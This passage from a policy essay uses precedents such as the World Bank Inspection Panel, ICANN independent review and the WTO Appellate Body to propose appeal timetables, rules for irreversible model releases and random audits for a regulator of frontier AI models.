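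Some reversals did not involve a finding of error. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, decided more than three quarters of its early cases against the platforms. In many of these, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the post. A default rule gives companies a reason to cooperate, and an AI tribunal could use one against a developer that withheld test results. But the tribunal should count default decisions separately from those in which it found an error.

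**The World Bank Inspection Panel** is the most relevant of the five for communities affected by a project, because they can bring a case themselves. In its first 30 years it received more than 160 requests and investigated about a quarter of them. Its first case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal. Local people complained in 1994 that the Bank had broken its own policies on the environment and resettlement. The Panel largely agreed, and in 1995 the Bank's new president withdrew support for the dam.

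Most cases end less dramatically. The Panel can find that the Bank broke its rules, but it can't stop a project or award compensation. The Bank's managers propose a remedy and its board approves it, so villagers depend on the institution they complained about to put things right. An AI body could still copy how cases begin. A small group with a plausible account of harm could start an inquiry without paying a filing fee or first proving which technical fault caused the harm.

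In **ICANN's independent review**, outside arbitrators give complainants a binding ruling on whether ICANN has broken its own bylaws. Between 2010 and 2022, at least eight claimants won in whole or in part. Nearly all of them were applicants for domain names or businesses that sell them, probably because a case can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Winning a review on procedural grounds may not change the outcome, as a dispute over the .africa domain shows. ICANN had stopped considering DotConnectAfrica's application after governments objected. In 2014 arbitrators ordered ICANN not to give the domain to a rival while they heard the case, and in 2015 they ruled that ICANN had acted improperly. ICANN evaluated the application again, and it failed again. The rival, which the African Union supported, began running .africa in 2017. The review made ICANN follow its rules but delayed the domain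 by about three years.

**The WTO Appellate Body** shows how a government can disable an appeal system without leaving it. The Appellate Body had seven members and needed three to hear a case. New appointments required consensus, and from 2017 the United States blocked them, arguing that the members exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. By December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear a case. Other governments have made more than 90 proposals to restart appointments, and the United States has blocked them all.

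A government that loses before a trade panel can still appeal, even though the appeals body has no members. The panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so appealing blocks it indefinitely. Governments have done this about 30 times. The EU, China and several others have agreed to use arbitrators among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined them.

Letting members stay in office until their replacements arrived would have limited the damage, as would letting a panel's ruling take effect whenever nobody was available to hear the appeal. An AI tribunal needs both rules, particularly if the United States and China have to agree on its judges.

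### Do appeals delay urgent safety measures?

A regulator that finds a dangerous model needs to act before the model causes harm. If the developer could suspend the regulator's order simply by appealing, the model might stay available for months. Even the D.C. Circuit's expedited review of Anthropic's case took 200 days from petition to ruling. A developer with good lawyers can usually find something to dispute, such as the design of a test.

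The usual reply is that the order can take effect at once and expire unless a reviewer quickly confirms it. The calculation for the draft treaty's 30-day halt supports this, since a risk of only about 0.1% was enough to justify a brief halt. The reviewer can then ask for stronger evidence before extending the halt.

But 30 days is a long time for a company or its customers to wait if the regulator is wrong. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June lasted 18 days, so a 30-day review would have finished too late to shorten them. Ordinary court review would also have been difficult, because American export-control law exempts most decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies.

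A workable timetable might give the regulator three days to disclose its reasons and any evidence that isn't secret, and give the reviewer two weeks to hold a hearing and rule. The order would lapse if the reviewer missed the deadline, and the regulator could renew it only with new evidence, so that it couldn't extend a two-week order indefinitely. The California court's injunction after 17 days suggests that judges can work at roughly this speed when the record is short. Assessing an unfamiliar technical danger would be much harder for them, so the reviewer should be a standing panel whose members already have security clearance and access to independent testers.

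Releases that nobody can undo need the opposite rule. Suppose a regulator lets a developer publish a model's weights, and a hospital association appeals. If publication goes ahead during the appeal, winning would not help the hospitals, because nobody can recall the copies. The permission should therefore take effect only after the deadline for appeals has passed and the reviewer has dealt with any serious ones. A model that runs only on the developer's own computers could be released during the appeal, because the reviewer can still have it withdrawn. In both cases, the option that is easier to reverse stands while the appeal continues. This would mostly meet the objection about delay, though a rival could still hold up a publication for a week or two with a plausible but mistaken complaint.

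### Checking the decisions nobody appeals

Appeal statistics can't reveal the 60 wrong decisions in the example, but an audit could. An independent team would take a random sample of the 915 decisions that nobody appealed and examine each afresh, without knowing what the regulator had decided. In a sample of 200, the team would expect to find about 13 errors, and could then estimate that between about 30 and 90 of the 915 were wrong. A regulator of frontier models might make only a few dozen major decisions a year, so the team could examine all of them.

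The audit would have to distinguish needless restrictions from dangerous releases. If most uncorrected errors were dangerous releases, that would be good evidence for giving hospitals and other affected groups a right to appeal. The auditors could also be wrong, particularly about a model that was never released to the public, so they should record their predictions (for example, that defenders would fix a certain flaw within a month) and check them later.

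Resolving the dispute about delay would require different data. For every urgent order, the regulator would publish when it took effect, when a reviewer first ruled, and whether later evidence showed the order was justified. Researchers could then add up the days unjustified orders stayed in force and the days appeals suspended justified ones, along with the harm in each period. Where the law allowed it, a regulator could also send a random half of its less urgent decisions to automatic review. If the later audit found clearly fewer errors in that half, the review would be correcting mistakes, and the regulator could compare that benefit with the extra weeks the review took.
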